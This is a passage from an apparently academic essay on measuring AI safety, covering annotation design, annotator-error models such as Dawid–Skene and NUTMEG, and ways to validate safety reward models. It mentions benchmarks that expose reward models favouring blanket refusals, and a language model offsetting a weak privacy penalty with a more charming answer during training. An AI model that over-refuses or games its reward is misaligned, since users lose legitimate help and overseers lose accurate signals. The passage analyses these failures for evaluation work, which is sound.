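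Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules from demographic groups that a majority vote would override. When any one rule is enough for an unsafe verdict, each added rule makes the standard stricter and may increase over-refusal. An accountable developer or regulator therefore has to decide which groups' rules to include, publish the list and explain any omissions.

### When the policy changes

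On a reflective view, a new policy doesn't change how safe a response is, so old ratings remain valid. A stricter policy only raises the passing threshold, say from 4 to 5 on a seven-point safety scale. Moving the threshold doesn't work if the policy changes which harms matter. If a developer decides to allow political opinions, a response that scored 3 for expressing one should now pass, while a response that scored 3 for disclosing a diagnosis should not. No threshold can separate two responses with the same score, so the developer has to relabel everything.

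With separate answers, many policy changes require less new annotation. A developer using DICES-350 could allow political opinions by applying the same rule to the other questions, without collecting new answers. Adding a harm requires new answers only for responses that currently pass, because the rest will stay unsafe. If 3,000 of 10,000 responses are already unsafe and each response needs three annotators, the new question requires 21,000 answers, compared with 510,000 for repeating the whole form with 17 questions. Asking a single overall question again would require only 30,000 answers, but the next policy change would require another 30,000. These savings depend on keeping the individual answers and not just the overall label.

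Neither design can handle every policy change. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replaced a policy on illicit behaviour that depended on whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, judged by features such as procedural guidance, troubleshooting and the disclosure of sensitive data. Labels that describe only the request, however detailed, can't be converted into labels under the new policy.

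### Ratings or comparisons

A reflective view favours pairwise comparison. If safety is one scale, annotators can say which of two responses is less safe even if they use numbers differently, and an annotator's strictness cancels out because it applies to both responses. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents a dataset of images and text with five safety levels, notes that people find it hard to choose between neighbouring levels, so it checked the labels by asking annotators which of two examples was riskier.

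Comparisons work less well across different harms. Suppose three annotators rank privacy violations, bad advice and violence from worst to least bad. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them advice, violence, privacy, and the third ranks them violence, privacy, advice. By two votes to one, privacy is worse than advice, advice is worse than violence, and violence is worse than privacy. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and treat the disagreement as noise.

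For policy compliance, the developer needs an absolute judgment of each response, since a response can break a rule whether or not another response is worse. OpenAI's reviewers rated the safety of responses from 0 to 3 but ranked them for helpfulness. Comparisons are still useful for measuring severity within one type of harm. The accountable party can also use them to help set weights, for example by judging directly how many insults would be as bad as one disclosed diagnosis.

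### Spending 12,000 answers

At the density of DICES-350, 12,000 answers would cover only six conversations. A developer with that budget could instead ask ten people one overall question about each of 1,200 responses, or ask three people 16 questions about each of 250 responses:

| | Overall question | Itemized form |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,200 | 250 |
| Standard error if 20% are unsafe, ignoring annotator error | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
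| Expected cases of a harm found in 1% of responses | 12, but not identified | 2.5 |
| Separate rate for each harm | No | Yes, but imprecise for rare harms |
| Recalculation after dropping a harm | No | Yes |

The overall design is better for estimating the total unsafe rate, ranking responses, and measuring how divided opinion is. If 30% of people consider a response unsafe, a majority of three annotators will call it unsafe 22% of the time, while at least six out of ten will do so only 5% of the time. However, it can't show whether a language model's problem is privacy or violence.

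An itemized design can measure each harm separately, but a random sample of 250 responses has an 8% chance of containing no example of a harm that occurs in 1% of responses. In DiagSafe, three language models had similar overall unsafe rates, of 19% to 21%, but their rates for radiological and nuclear harm ranged from 12% to 26%. Chance may explain much of this gap, because the percentages imply only about 50 responses per model in that category, and Li and colleagues highlighted the gap as the largest among 34 categories.

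Deliberate sampling helps developers find rare violations. Suppose a keyword search picks out 2% of responses, of which 40% disclose private information, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If the developer samples 50 responses from the first group and 200 from the rest, the sample will contain about 20 disclosures, compared with about 2.5 in a random sample of the same size. The raw rate of 8% is far too high, but weighting each group by its share of all responses gives an estimate of about 1%.

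Research on how to split an annotation budget gives conflicting advice because the goals differ. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one measure, the best number of annotators per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each person's behaviour across conversations. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest.

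Counting answers also overstates the work the itemized form takes, because much of that work is reading. The overall design needs 12,000 readings and the itemized design only 750. DICES-350 annotators took a median of two minutes to answer all the questions about a conversation. At that rate, the itemized design would take about 25 hours. If an overall verdict takes 30 seconds, the overall design would take 100 hours. In the same 100 hours, three annotators could each complete the itemized form for 1,000 responses.

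A developer can also combine the designs. Two people could answer the overall question for each of 2,000 responses, using 4,000 answers. If they flag 200, two people could then complete the itemized form for those 200 and for 50 unflagged responses, using the remaining 8,000 answers. About 20 of the 2,000 responses would contain the 1% harm. If the first stage catches 16 of these, the second stage will have far more examples than a random sample of 250 would. But the 50 unflagged responses have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the four that the first stage missed. This makes the combined design a poor choice for harms that people tend to overlook unless asked about them, as they might overlook one sentence about a teacher at the end of good medical advice.

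## Modelling annotator error and disagreement

An annotator may call the lithium response safe because they overlooked the sentence about Helen Marsh, which is an error, or because they read it and considered it harmless, which may be a disagreement with the policy. A developer who wants to correct errors without erasing disagreement needs a model of how annotators reached each verdict.

### A hidden label and a confusion matrix

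In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model that many later methods build on. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, it assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. With two labels, it comes down to a catch rate (how often the annotator flags unsafe responses) and a false-alarm rate (how often they flag safe ones). Given the true label z, annotators answer independently, so the probability of their verdicts y_1 to y_M is

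P(y_1, …, y_M) = Σ_z P(z) × P(y_1 | z) × … × P(y_M | z).

Dawid and Skene assumed that neither the true labels nor the annotators' confusion matrices are known, and estimated both using expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between two calculations. The first applies Bayes' rule, using the current estimates of the confusion matrices, to find the probability that each response is unsafe. The second uses those probabilities in place of the true labels to count each annotator's expected mistakes and update the confusion matrices.

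Suppose Amy, Ben and Cara each judge the same 100 responses:

| Who says "unsafe" | Responses | Majority verdict | Probability unsafe, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | Unsafe | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Amy and Ben | 6 | Unsafe | 98% | 99% |
| Amy and Cara | 2 | Unsafe | 88% | 89% |
| Ben and Cara | 2 | Unsafe | 44% | 35% |
| Amy only | 1 | Safe | 43% | 54% |
| Ben only | 8 | Safe | 8% | 7% |
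| Cara only | 16 | Safe | 1% | 1% |
| Nobody | 55 | Safe | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The majority verdicts serve as a first guess at the labels, with 20 responses unsafe and 80 safe. Amy flagged 18 of the 20 and one of the 80, so her catch rate is 90% and her false-alarm rate is 1.25%. Ben's rates are 90% and 10%, and Cara's are 70% and 20%.

The developer then uses Bayes' rule to revise the labels. For the response that only Amy flagged, this gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0054 for "unsafe" and 0.8 × 0.0125 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072 for "safe", so the probability that it is unsafe is 0.0054/0.0126, or 43%. In the second round, the developer recalculates everyone's error rates, counting this response as 43% unsafe, and revises the labels again. Amy seldom flags a response that the others don't, so her verdict now outweighs the other two combined.

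Ibrahim and colleagues note that EM may settle on a solution that is only locally best, so the starting point matters. The model would also fit equally well if "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped throughout. Starting from the majority verdict rules out the swapped solution, on the assumption that most annotators are usually right. With three annotators, the model has seven unknowns (the share of unsafe responses and six error rates) to fit seven independent frequencies, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model, as it was for one trait with three indicators.

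The Dawid–Skene model is reflective, with a hidden label in place of a continuous trait. If a share p of responses is unsafe, the covariance between Amy's and Ben's verdicts is

p(1 − p) × (c_A − f_A) × (c_B − f_B),

where c is a catch rate and f a false-alarm rate. The difference c − f acts as a loading, and with four annotators the tetrads should vanish. Xu and Jurgens (2026), who survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus*, describe the models in this family as assuming one hidden label per item and treating disagreement as noise around it.

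### Difficult items and careless annotators

The Dawid–Skene model gives an annotator the same error rates on every response. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds the difficulty of each item. In the notation of Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, the probability of a correct label is

σ(θ × e^γ),

where θ is the annotator's ability and e^γ is smaller for harder items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when e^γ is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25.

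In GLAD, an annotator with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the item. In the Rasch model, σ(θ − b), an annotator with an ability of 2 would be right only 27% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 3. This difference matters for items such as a long answer with an unsafe disclosure at the end, which most careful readers might miss. GLAD can't represent an item that most able annotators get wrong, so it treats a large "safe" majority among them as evidence that the response is safe.

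MACE, from 2013, models careless annotators. On each item, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", answering without regard to the item. Suppose Amy spams on 10% of items and says "safe" in 80% of those cases. Her catch rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%, and her false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The difference, 90%, is the share of items on which she doesn't spam. With two labels, MACE's measure of competence is therefore the same quantity that acts as a loading in the Dawid–Skene model.

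Both models are reflective because the hidden label still causes the ratings, which are independent given that label and the properties of the item and annotators. Wullschleger and colleagues compared all three models with versions of item response theory on six datasets with expert-confirmed labels. The item response models performed best on four of the six, by small margins, while Dawid–Skene did well on photographs of lookalike animals, where people confuse particular species. A photograph of an animal has one correct label, so these tests favour models that assume one. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of ability could be biased against annotators with valid minority views.

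### Dawid–Skene on safety verdicts

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) found what looks like this bias in DICES, a dataset in which dozens of people judged each chatbot reply. The Dawid–Skene model gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 98% of those in DICES-350. It estimated that annotators recognised unsafe replies 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61%, little better than chance. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

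The near-certainty follows from treating every verdict as independent evidence. Suppose 100 annotators each have a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, and they split 70 to 30 in favour of "unsafe". Each "unsafe" verdict multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by 0.80/0.45, and each "safe" verdict multiplies them by 0.20/0.55. Starting from even odds, the result is about 20,000 to 1, so the label shows almost no sign that 30 annotators disagreed.

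Kohli also measured how far the labels were from the full crowd's split, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With ten annotators per conversation in DICES-350, the divergence was 4.29 for the Dawid–Skene labels and 0.32 for simple vote shares. Kohli cautions that this comparison uses the raw split as its standard, so someone who believes in a hidden label could object that it penalises Dawid–Skene for estimating that label. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label differ, but not that the vote shares are correct. It also tested only the simplest version of the model, on data with two labels.

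A developer who does want the split needs to know how many annotators are enough. Kohli trained a small language model to predict the split for each DICES-990 conversation, using labels from 3 to 58 annotators. Labels from three annotators gave 90% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 62% of the improvement in predicting which conversations divide people. With 20 annotators, the figures were 97% and 90%. Kohli calls this part of the study exploratory. The gap at three annotators makes sense, though, because three people can show which way opinion leans but will often all accept a reply that a fifth of the public would reject.

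The low figure of 50% to 61% for recognising safe replies may come from annotators who rarely err on individual questions, a possibility Kohli doesn't consider. In DICES, one "yes" is enough for an unsafe verdict, so on a 16-question form, an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" 3% of the time will pass only 61% of safe replies, and one with a 4% error rate will pass only 52%.

### Error in each component

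To represent such slips, a model has to put the error where it occurs. Let h_j be 1 if harm j is present in a response and 0 if it isn't, and let x_ij be annotator i's answer about it. Then

P(x_ij = 1 | h_j) = c_ij if h_j = 1, and f_ij if h_j = 0,

z = g(h_1, …, h_K).

Each annotator has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each harm. An aggregation rule g now determines the overall label z from the harms, so z is no longer a hidden cause of the verdicts. The answers about each harm are still reflective indicators of it, as in the mixed model.

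Suppose half of all unsafe responses contain an obvious threat and the other half contain a brief disclosure. Amy and Ben each catch 95% of the threats and 35% of the disclosures, and their mistakes are independent for each harm. Across all unsafe responses, Ben flags 79% of those that Amy flags but only 39% of those that she misses, because Amy's verdict is evidence of which harm the response contains. The central assumption of Dawid–Skene therefore fails for the overall label even though it holds for each harm.

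#### The order of aggregation

Component errors also make it important to combine the answers in the right order. Suppose three annotators answer 16 questions about a safe response, and each wrongly says "yes" to 2% of them, independently. If the developer first combines each annotator's answers, the chance that a given annotator flags the response is 1 − 0.98^16, or 27.6%. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

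3 × 0.276² × 0.724 + 0.276³ ≈ 18.7%.

If the developer instead takes the majority on each question first, a false flag requires at least two annotators to make the same mistake. The chance of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, for one question and about 1.9% across 16 questions. Out of 1,000 safe responses, the first method wrongly flags 187 and the second 19. The first method does worse because it counts Amy's mistake about violence and Ben's mistake about politics as agreement.

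With five annotators, the rates are 13.3% and 0.1%, so extra annotators help the second method far more. With a longer form, they could even make the first method worse. If the form had 35 or more questions, each annotator would wrongly flag more than half of all safe responses, and adding annotators would make a wrong majority more likely.

The second method, which takes the majority vote on each question, has the opposite weakness because it can miss real harms. Suppose three annotators all object to a response that mocks an ethnic group, but Amy ticks "hateful content", Ben ticks "unfair bias" and Cara ticks "harassment". No question gets more than one vote, so the response passes even though everyone called it unsafe. If each annotator picks one of three suitable boxes at random, all three will pick different boxes 22% of the time. Combining each annotator's answers into a single verdict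 before taking the majority vote would catch all of these cases.

A compromise is to merge overlapping questions before voting. If the developer sorts the 16 questions into four groups of four, counts a "yes" to any question as a "yes" for its group, and takes the annotators' majority vote on each group, the false-flag rate is 6.7%. The three annotators who objected to the mockery will now agree, as long as the questions they marked "yes" are in the same group. The grouping depends on what the questions mean, so the developer has to justify it from the policy.

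The developer could also fit a separate Dawid–Skene model to each question, but this requires a lot of data. With three annotators and 16 questions, the developer would have to estimate 112 unknowns instead of seven. A harm that occurs in 1% of 1,000 responses provides only about ten examples, so an estimated catch rate of 80% would have a standard error of 13 percentage points even if the developer knew which responses contained the harm. One remedy is partial pooling, which assumes that annotators' error rates come from a shared distribution, so that estimates based on few examples move towards the average. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2018 comparison in which partial pooling gave the best balance between flexibility and reliability.

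### Error in the rule, and different weights

Even perfect answers can lead to a wrong label if the aggregation rule is wrong. Suppose a form asks whether a response gives medical advice, and the rule labels a response unsafe if the answer to any question is "yes". Five careful annotators all answer "yes" for a version of the lithium response that doesn't mention Helen Marsh, so the rule labels sound advice about ibuprofen unsafe. Adding annotators won't help, and Dawid–Skene would assign their answer a probability near 1, because nobody disagreed. The developer can find this error only by comparing the computed labels with the policy or with the harm that responses do.

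Annotators who give a single overall verdict each apply their own rule. Suppose the log-odds that Amy calls a response unsafe are −3, plus 4 if it discloses private information and 4 if it gives dangerous advice. Ben also starts from −3, but adds 1 for a disclosure and 5 for dangerous advice. Both notice every instance of either harm. Amy flags 73% of the responses whose only harm is a disclosure, and Ben flags 12%. When the only harm is dangerous advice, Amy flags 73% and Ben flags 88%. Ben will therefore look less competent than Amy in a dataset full of disclosures and more competent in one full of dangerous advice. A single confusion matrix can't represent this, because Ben differs from Amy in values rather than ability.

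Oesterling and colleagues use annotator policy models to estimate such rules from people's verdicts. They first had language models compile 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", from BeaverTails and mark which concepts each text contains. They then fitted a separate model to each annotator's verdicts. One version is a weighted sum like those for Amy and Ben. The other is a list of conditions, any one of which makes a text unsafe.

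The researchers used five language models to annotate the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons. Each pair of annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. The policy models predicted the five annotators' verdicts with 71% to 83% accuracy, so they were wrong at least about as often as two annotators disagreed. Some apparent differences in policy may therefore be errors in the fitted models. As a further check, the researchers edited texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had linked to an unsafe verdict. A large proportion of the annotators' verdicts changed to "safe", although some edits only added a disclaimer.

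On DICES-350, the method separated problems that a confusion matrix would have merged. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, though they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem. The others show that someone must decide whether a friendly deflection is good enough, because the policy didn't say.

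### A separate truth for each group or person

A less detailed approach keeps hidden labels but allows more than one per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a true label for every subgroup of annotators. In the model, an annotator who isn't spamming gives their subgroup's label. If older annotators consistently accept a response that younger ones reject, NUTMEG can give the response a separate label for each group and rate both groups as competent.

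Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, and five annotations per item. Its estimates of annotator competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which treated some sincere minority answers as spam. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little, since a few careless answers can look like a difference of opinion.

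Recovering a small group's labels takes many annotations per item. Five per item recovered the labels of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but even 15 were too few for a 10% minority. One reason is that five people chosen at random have a 59% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more annotations.

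On real data, labels from NUTMEG improved predictions of what each demographic group considers polite, but made no significant difference to predictions of what each considers offensive. Ivey and colleagues suggest that offensiveness judgements in their data did not vary systematically between the groups. People disagreed, for example, about whether encouraging remarks that contain swearing are offensive, and their demographics did not explain the disagreement. NUTMEG is still a reflective model with one hidden label per group, so it would treat such differences within a group as spam.

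Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, go further and allow a separate truth for each person. Their framework attributes variation in labels to item difficulty, annotators' stable habits, momentary lapses, and consistent differences in how a person interprets a particular item. They applied it to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and, two months later, reviewed all the labels, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

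When error meant departing from the consensus, it varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30. Defining error as giving a label that the annotator later rejected reversed this, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Ambiguous items produced more departures from the consensus but fewer labels that annotators later rejected, which suggests that annotators had reasons for their unusual answers.

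Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one, but their test gives mixed support. They say that if truths are individual, labelers and labeler-reviewer pairs should each account for much more variance than items do. The variance was 0.02 for labelers and 0.23 for pairs, compared with 0.94 for items. Only the strictness of the reviewers varied more than the items, at 1.16, and a reflective model can represent strictness as an intercept without giving anyone a separate truth. Four people are also too few to show how annotators in general differ. The review still seems worth copying, because an annotator who missed the sentence about Helen Marsh would probably withdraw the verdict on a second reading, while one who thought the sentence harmless would not.

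### Whether annotators have a preference to report

All these models assume that an annotator has a view, even if it is mistaken or unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF depends on three conditions: annotators share an understanding of the construct, they hold stable attitudes about it, and the task elicits those attitudes without distorting them. If any of these conditions fails, disagreement is no longer mostly random error that averaging can remove.

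They found failures of the second condition. In PRISM, one person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

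The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a person rated identical material at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the classification depended on the researchers' judgement, so they don't show that most annotations reflect no real opinion.

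Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence against random error. But the limits of the scale may explain part of the correlation, because random answers to clearly harmful prompts mostly fall below the deserved rating and pull the average down. If a prompt deserves a 90 and an annotator answers at random a fifth of the time, with random answers averaging 50, the annotator's mean rating will be 82.

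The strength of the critique depends on the construct. All three conditions matter if a developer wants to know what the public finds acceptable. Annotators checking compliance with a policy need no attitude towards the response, but they have to understand the rule, read carefully and give the same text the same answer each time. The critique is therefore strongest for broad questions about harm, which leave annotators to decide both what counts as harm and how much it counts.

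### What preference noise can represent

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into reward scores, can be derived by assuming that annotators add a random error to each response's score before picking the higher one. The closer the true scores, the more often the errors reverse the choice. If people pick one response 75% of the time, the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the model as a reasonable description of someone with a weak preference that varies with context. Adding a multiplier κ for each annotator, as in σ(κ(r(a) − r(b))), allows some people to be more consistent than others.

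However, like item response theory, the model can't distinguish annotators who waver from groups of annotators who consistently disagree. If 70% of choices favour one response, the gap is 0.85 whether each annotator chooses it 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose it. An even split gives a gap of zero whether annotators are indifferent, have no opinion or are strongly divided.

Differences in annotators' weights also distort the scores. Suppose a disclosure lowers a response's score by 4 for half the annotators and by 1 for the other half. The first group prefers the version without the disclosure 98% of the time and the second group 73%, which averages 86%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that average gives a gap of only 1.8, although the average penalty is 2.5, so the disagreement makes the disclosure look less serious than the average annotator thinks it is.

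Random choices have a similar effect. In the first example of the lithium response, a gap of 1.5 meant that annotators would prefer the version without the disclosure 82% of the time. If a fifth of the choices are random, that rate falls to 75% and the estimated gap falls to 1.1. When random choices are equally common for every harm, all the gaps shrink and the order of the harms stays the same. But if annotators have firm views about violence and no settled view about privacy, only the privacy gap will shrink. The reward model will then learn that privacy violations are minor, even though many annotators had no opinion about them.

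Systematic errors can also enter the scores. If annotators favour whichever response is on the left, and the developer always puts the longer one there, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher. Showing the responses in random order prevents this, but the annotators' bias then makes their choices more random, which shrinks the gaps between scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that developers could add parameters for individual annotators and items, but argue that responses with no information about values need different treatment from those that depend on context. Extra parameters also can't recover information that the developer never collected. If each annotator sees a pair only once, a 70–30 split looks the same whether individuals waver or two groups firmly disagree. Showing annotators the same pair again some weeks later would distinguish the two cases. Firm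 annotators would repeat their choice every time, while wavering ones would do so only 58% of the time.

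## Validating a safety reward model

After training a reward model, a developer needs to check whether its score measures safety. Most standard tests of validity come from psychology and assume that a score reflects an underlying trait. If safety is instead a composite of harms, those tests could lead the developer to reject a good reward model or approve a bad one.

### Tests for a trait and tests for a composite

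Kruasom matches each kind of measurement model with the evidence that can count for or against it. Applied to a reward model, the two lists look like this:

| Question | If safety is a trait | If safety is a composite |
|---|---|---|
| Do scores for different harms rise and fall together? | They should | They need not, so alpha is irrelevant |
| Does one dimension explain the scores? | It should | The answer has no bearing on validity |
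| Does the score work equally well for all languages and groups? | Loadings and intercepts should match | Accuracy on each harm should match |
| Do other methods agree? | They should agree on the overall score | They should agree on each harm |
| Do the tests cover every harm? | A reasonable sample is enough | They must |
| Is the score accurate for each harm? | A weak spot suggests a faulty test | A weak spot is a missing part of safety |
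| Do different weights change the results? | They should make little difference | They may, so someone has to justify them |
| Do two harms overlap? | Overlap helps errors cancel | Overlap can count one harm twice |
| Does the score predict outside outcomes? | It should predict any effect of the trait | It should predict outcomes that depend on the same harms |

A developer can easily check whether the choice of weights changes which reward model scores higher. Suppose reward model A is 95% accurate on privacy, 80% on harmful advice and 90% on violence, while B is 80%, 92% and 92% accurate. With equal weights, A averages 88.3% and B averages 88.0%. If harmful advice counts double, A averages 86.3% and B averages 89.0%. A developer who reports only the equal-weight result has chosen how much harmful advice matters, perhaps without noticing.

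Tests for a single dimension can mislead even researchers who treat safety as a trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark scores seemed to be a proxy for model size. Large reward models may likewise score better than small ones on every type of harm, which would produce a strong first factor whether or not safety is a single trait.

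Agreement between methods is weak evidence if the methods make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful. Llama-Guard-3, a separate guard model, missed 15 of the same 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. A developer who used one of these judges to validate the other would overestimate the accuracy of both.

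Choosing indicators by their correlation with an outside outcome, like pruning them by alpha, could remove questions about rare harms such as weapon instructions. Muñoz suggests keeping the indicators that correlate with a global measure of the construct, but these questions correlate weakly with experts' overall verdicts, even if the experts call every instance unsafe. A developer should look at the size of each indicator's effect on the verdict rather than the correlation.

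### What benchmark averages hide

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores the better response higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pairs are about privacy. A reward model that guesses at random on those pairs and gets every other pair right will get 25 wrong on average, for an overall accuracy of 97.5%. If it instead always preferred the response that discloses private information, it would still score 95%.

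If one trait determined performance on every harm, a reward model that was excellent on violence would also be good on privacy. An overall average is therefore a reasonable summary on the trait view, but on the composite view the developer needs a separate figure for each harm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite. It advises developers of such benchmarks to measure each component separately. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods matter more once a developer splits a test set into small categories.

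*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, 450 of them about safety. Each safety prompt comes with one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. The reward model has to score the first one highest, so guessing is right 25% of the time. This format tests whether a reward model recognises when to refuse, but as the paper describes it, a model that preferred any refusal to any answer could get every safety prompt right, even if it couldn't tell a mildly harmful answer from a disastrous one.

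The final score is the average of the six domains, so safety counts for a sixth. A 10-point loss on safety can therefore be offset by a 10-point gain on following precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reward model, averages 79.5, ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at 75.3. On safety, however, Gemini scores 88.1 and the Skywork model 96.9, so Gemini makes nearly four times as many safety errors. The average is a sensible guide for someone who values the six domains equally, which a developer choosing a safety reward model is unlikely to do.

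The safety test in *RM-Bench* (2024) has one part with requests that a language model should refuse and another with harmless requests that look alarming. The researchers produced the bad responses to the harmless requests by instructing a language model to refuse whenever it was unsure. A reward model that always prefers refusals scores 100% on the first part and 0% on the second. Its average is 50%, the same as that of a reward model that always prefers compliance or one that guesses. An evaluator can tell from the average that all three are poor, but needs the separate scores to see what is wrong with each.

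*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, also puts over-refusal and the detection of unsafe content in different groups. It tests whether benchmarks for the same concept correlate and those for different concepts don't. This is a test for traits, so a low correlation between two benchmarks that cover different harms may only mean that neither can replace the other.

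### Testing a composite with several outcomes

Accuracy on each harm doesn't show whether a reward model gives the harms the right weights. A MIMIC model, which has several causes and several outcomes, can help:

η = Σ γ_j h_j + δ

z_k = λ_k η + e_k

Here h_j is the severity of harm j in a response, η is overall harm, and z_k is an outcome such as a rating. The first equation is formative and the second is reflective. As Franke and colleagues showed, if the harms affect the outcomes only through η, each harm's effects on any two outcomes must have the same ratio. A developer can use the reward itself as one of the outcomes. Suppose a regression gives these effects for one unit of each harm:

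| Harm | Drop in experts' safety rating | Drop in readers' safety rating | Drop in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Harmful advice | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Violent content | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Every harm lowers the experts' ratings twice as much as the readers', so a single composite could explain both sets of ratings. The reward drops 0.8 times as much as the experts' rating for advice and violence, but only 0.2 times as much for privacy. The reward model therefore gives privacy a quarter of the weight it should have relative to the other two harms. An accuracy test could miss this, because the reward still falls when a response discloses something private, so the reward model would rank a version without the disclosure first. But during training, a language model could make up for the 0.2 drop with a slightly more charming answer.

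Any agreement between experts and readers that the three harms don't explain is part of δ, as in the survey of perceived health. If the reward doesn't vary with δ, it doesn't capture what both groups noticed beyond those harms.

A good overall fit isn't enough to validate a model. Franke and colleagues reanalysed data in which companies' legal, charitable and economic responsibility were supposed to make up "corporate citizenship", with customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment as the outcomes. The model seemed to fit acceptably, and all three components had significant weights. But when the researchers let economic responsibility affect the outcomes directly, the misfit fell from χ² = 15.62 with 6 degrees of freedom to 3.36 with 4. Economic responsibility mattered most for business performance, while the other two components mattered most for employee commitment. Checking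 each component's ratios would have revealed this difference.

The outcomes also have to differ from each other, as the film data showed, so using two guard models trained on similar data would not be a real test.

Some critics reject the method altogether. In *Material and Efficient Cause Interpretations of the Formative Model*, Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain (2014) argue that adding reflective outcomes changes the variable in the middle from something made up of its components into a separate thing that the components affect.

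Like Edwards's objection that parts can't cause a whole, this seems right for policy compliance, because no survey of readers could show that a rule-breaking response complies with the policy. It is weaker for perceived harm, where a MIMIC model can show whether the harms contribute as the developer supposed.

### Editing one harm at a time

Regression on ordinary responses can also confound a harm with other features of the response. Responses with private disclosures, for example, may be longer or friendlier than others, and the reward may depend on length or friendliness instead. A developer can avoid this by adding or removing a single harm and leaving the rest of the response unchanged. Kruasom recommends such experimental variation when several measurement models fit the same data.

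Here are four versions of the lithium response. The middle columns give the rewards that two composites would predict, and the last gives the scores of an invented reward model:

| Version | Sum of harms | Any violation | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Discloses the diagnosis | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Does both | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

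The sum predicts that the disclosure lowers the reward by 1.5 points whether or not the dose is dangerous. The any-violation rule predicts a drop of 3 points in an otherwise safe response and no drop in one that is already unsafe. The actual reward falls by 0.2 in both cases, so the reward model adds up harms but gives privacy little weight. Averaging over many edited responses would show whether this result is specific to one example.

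Someone who thinks of safety as a trait can use the same edits. The reward should then depend only on how safe the response is, so two edits that careful judges consider equally serious should lower the reward equally, even if one adds a threat and the other a diagnosis. On both views, edits irrelevant to safety should not change the reward.

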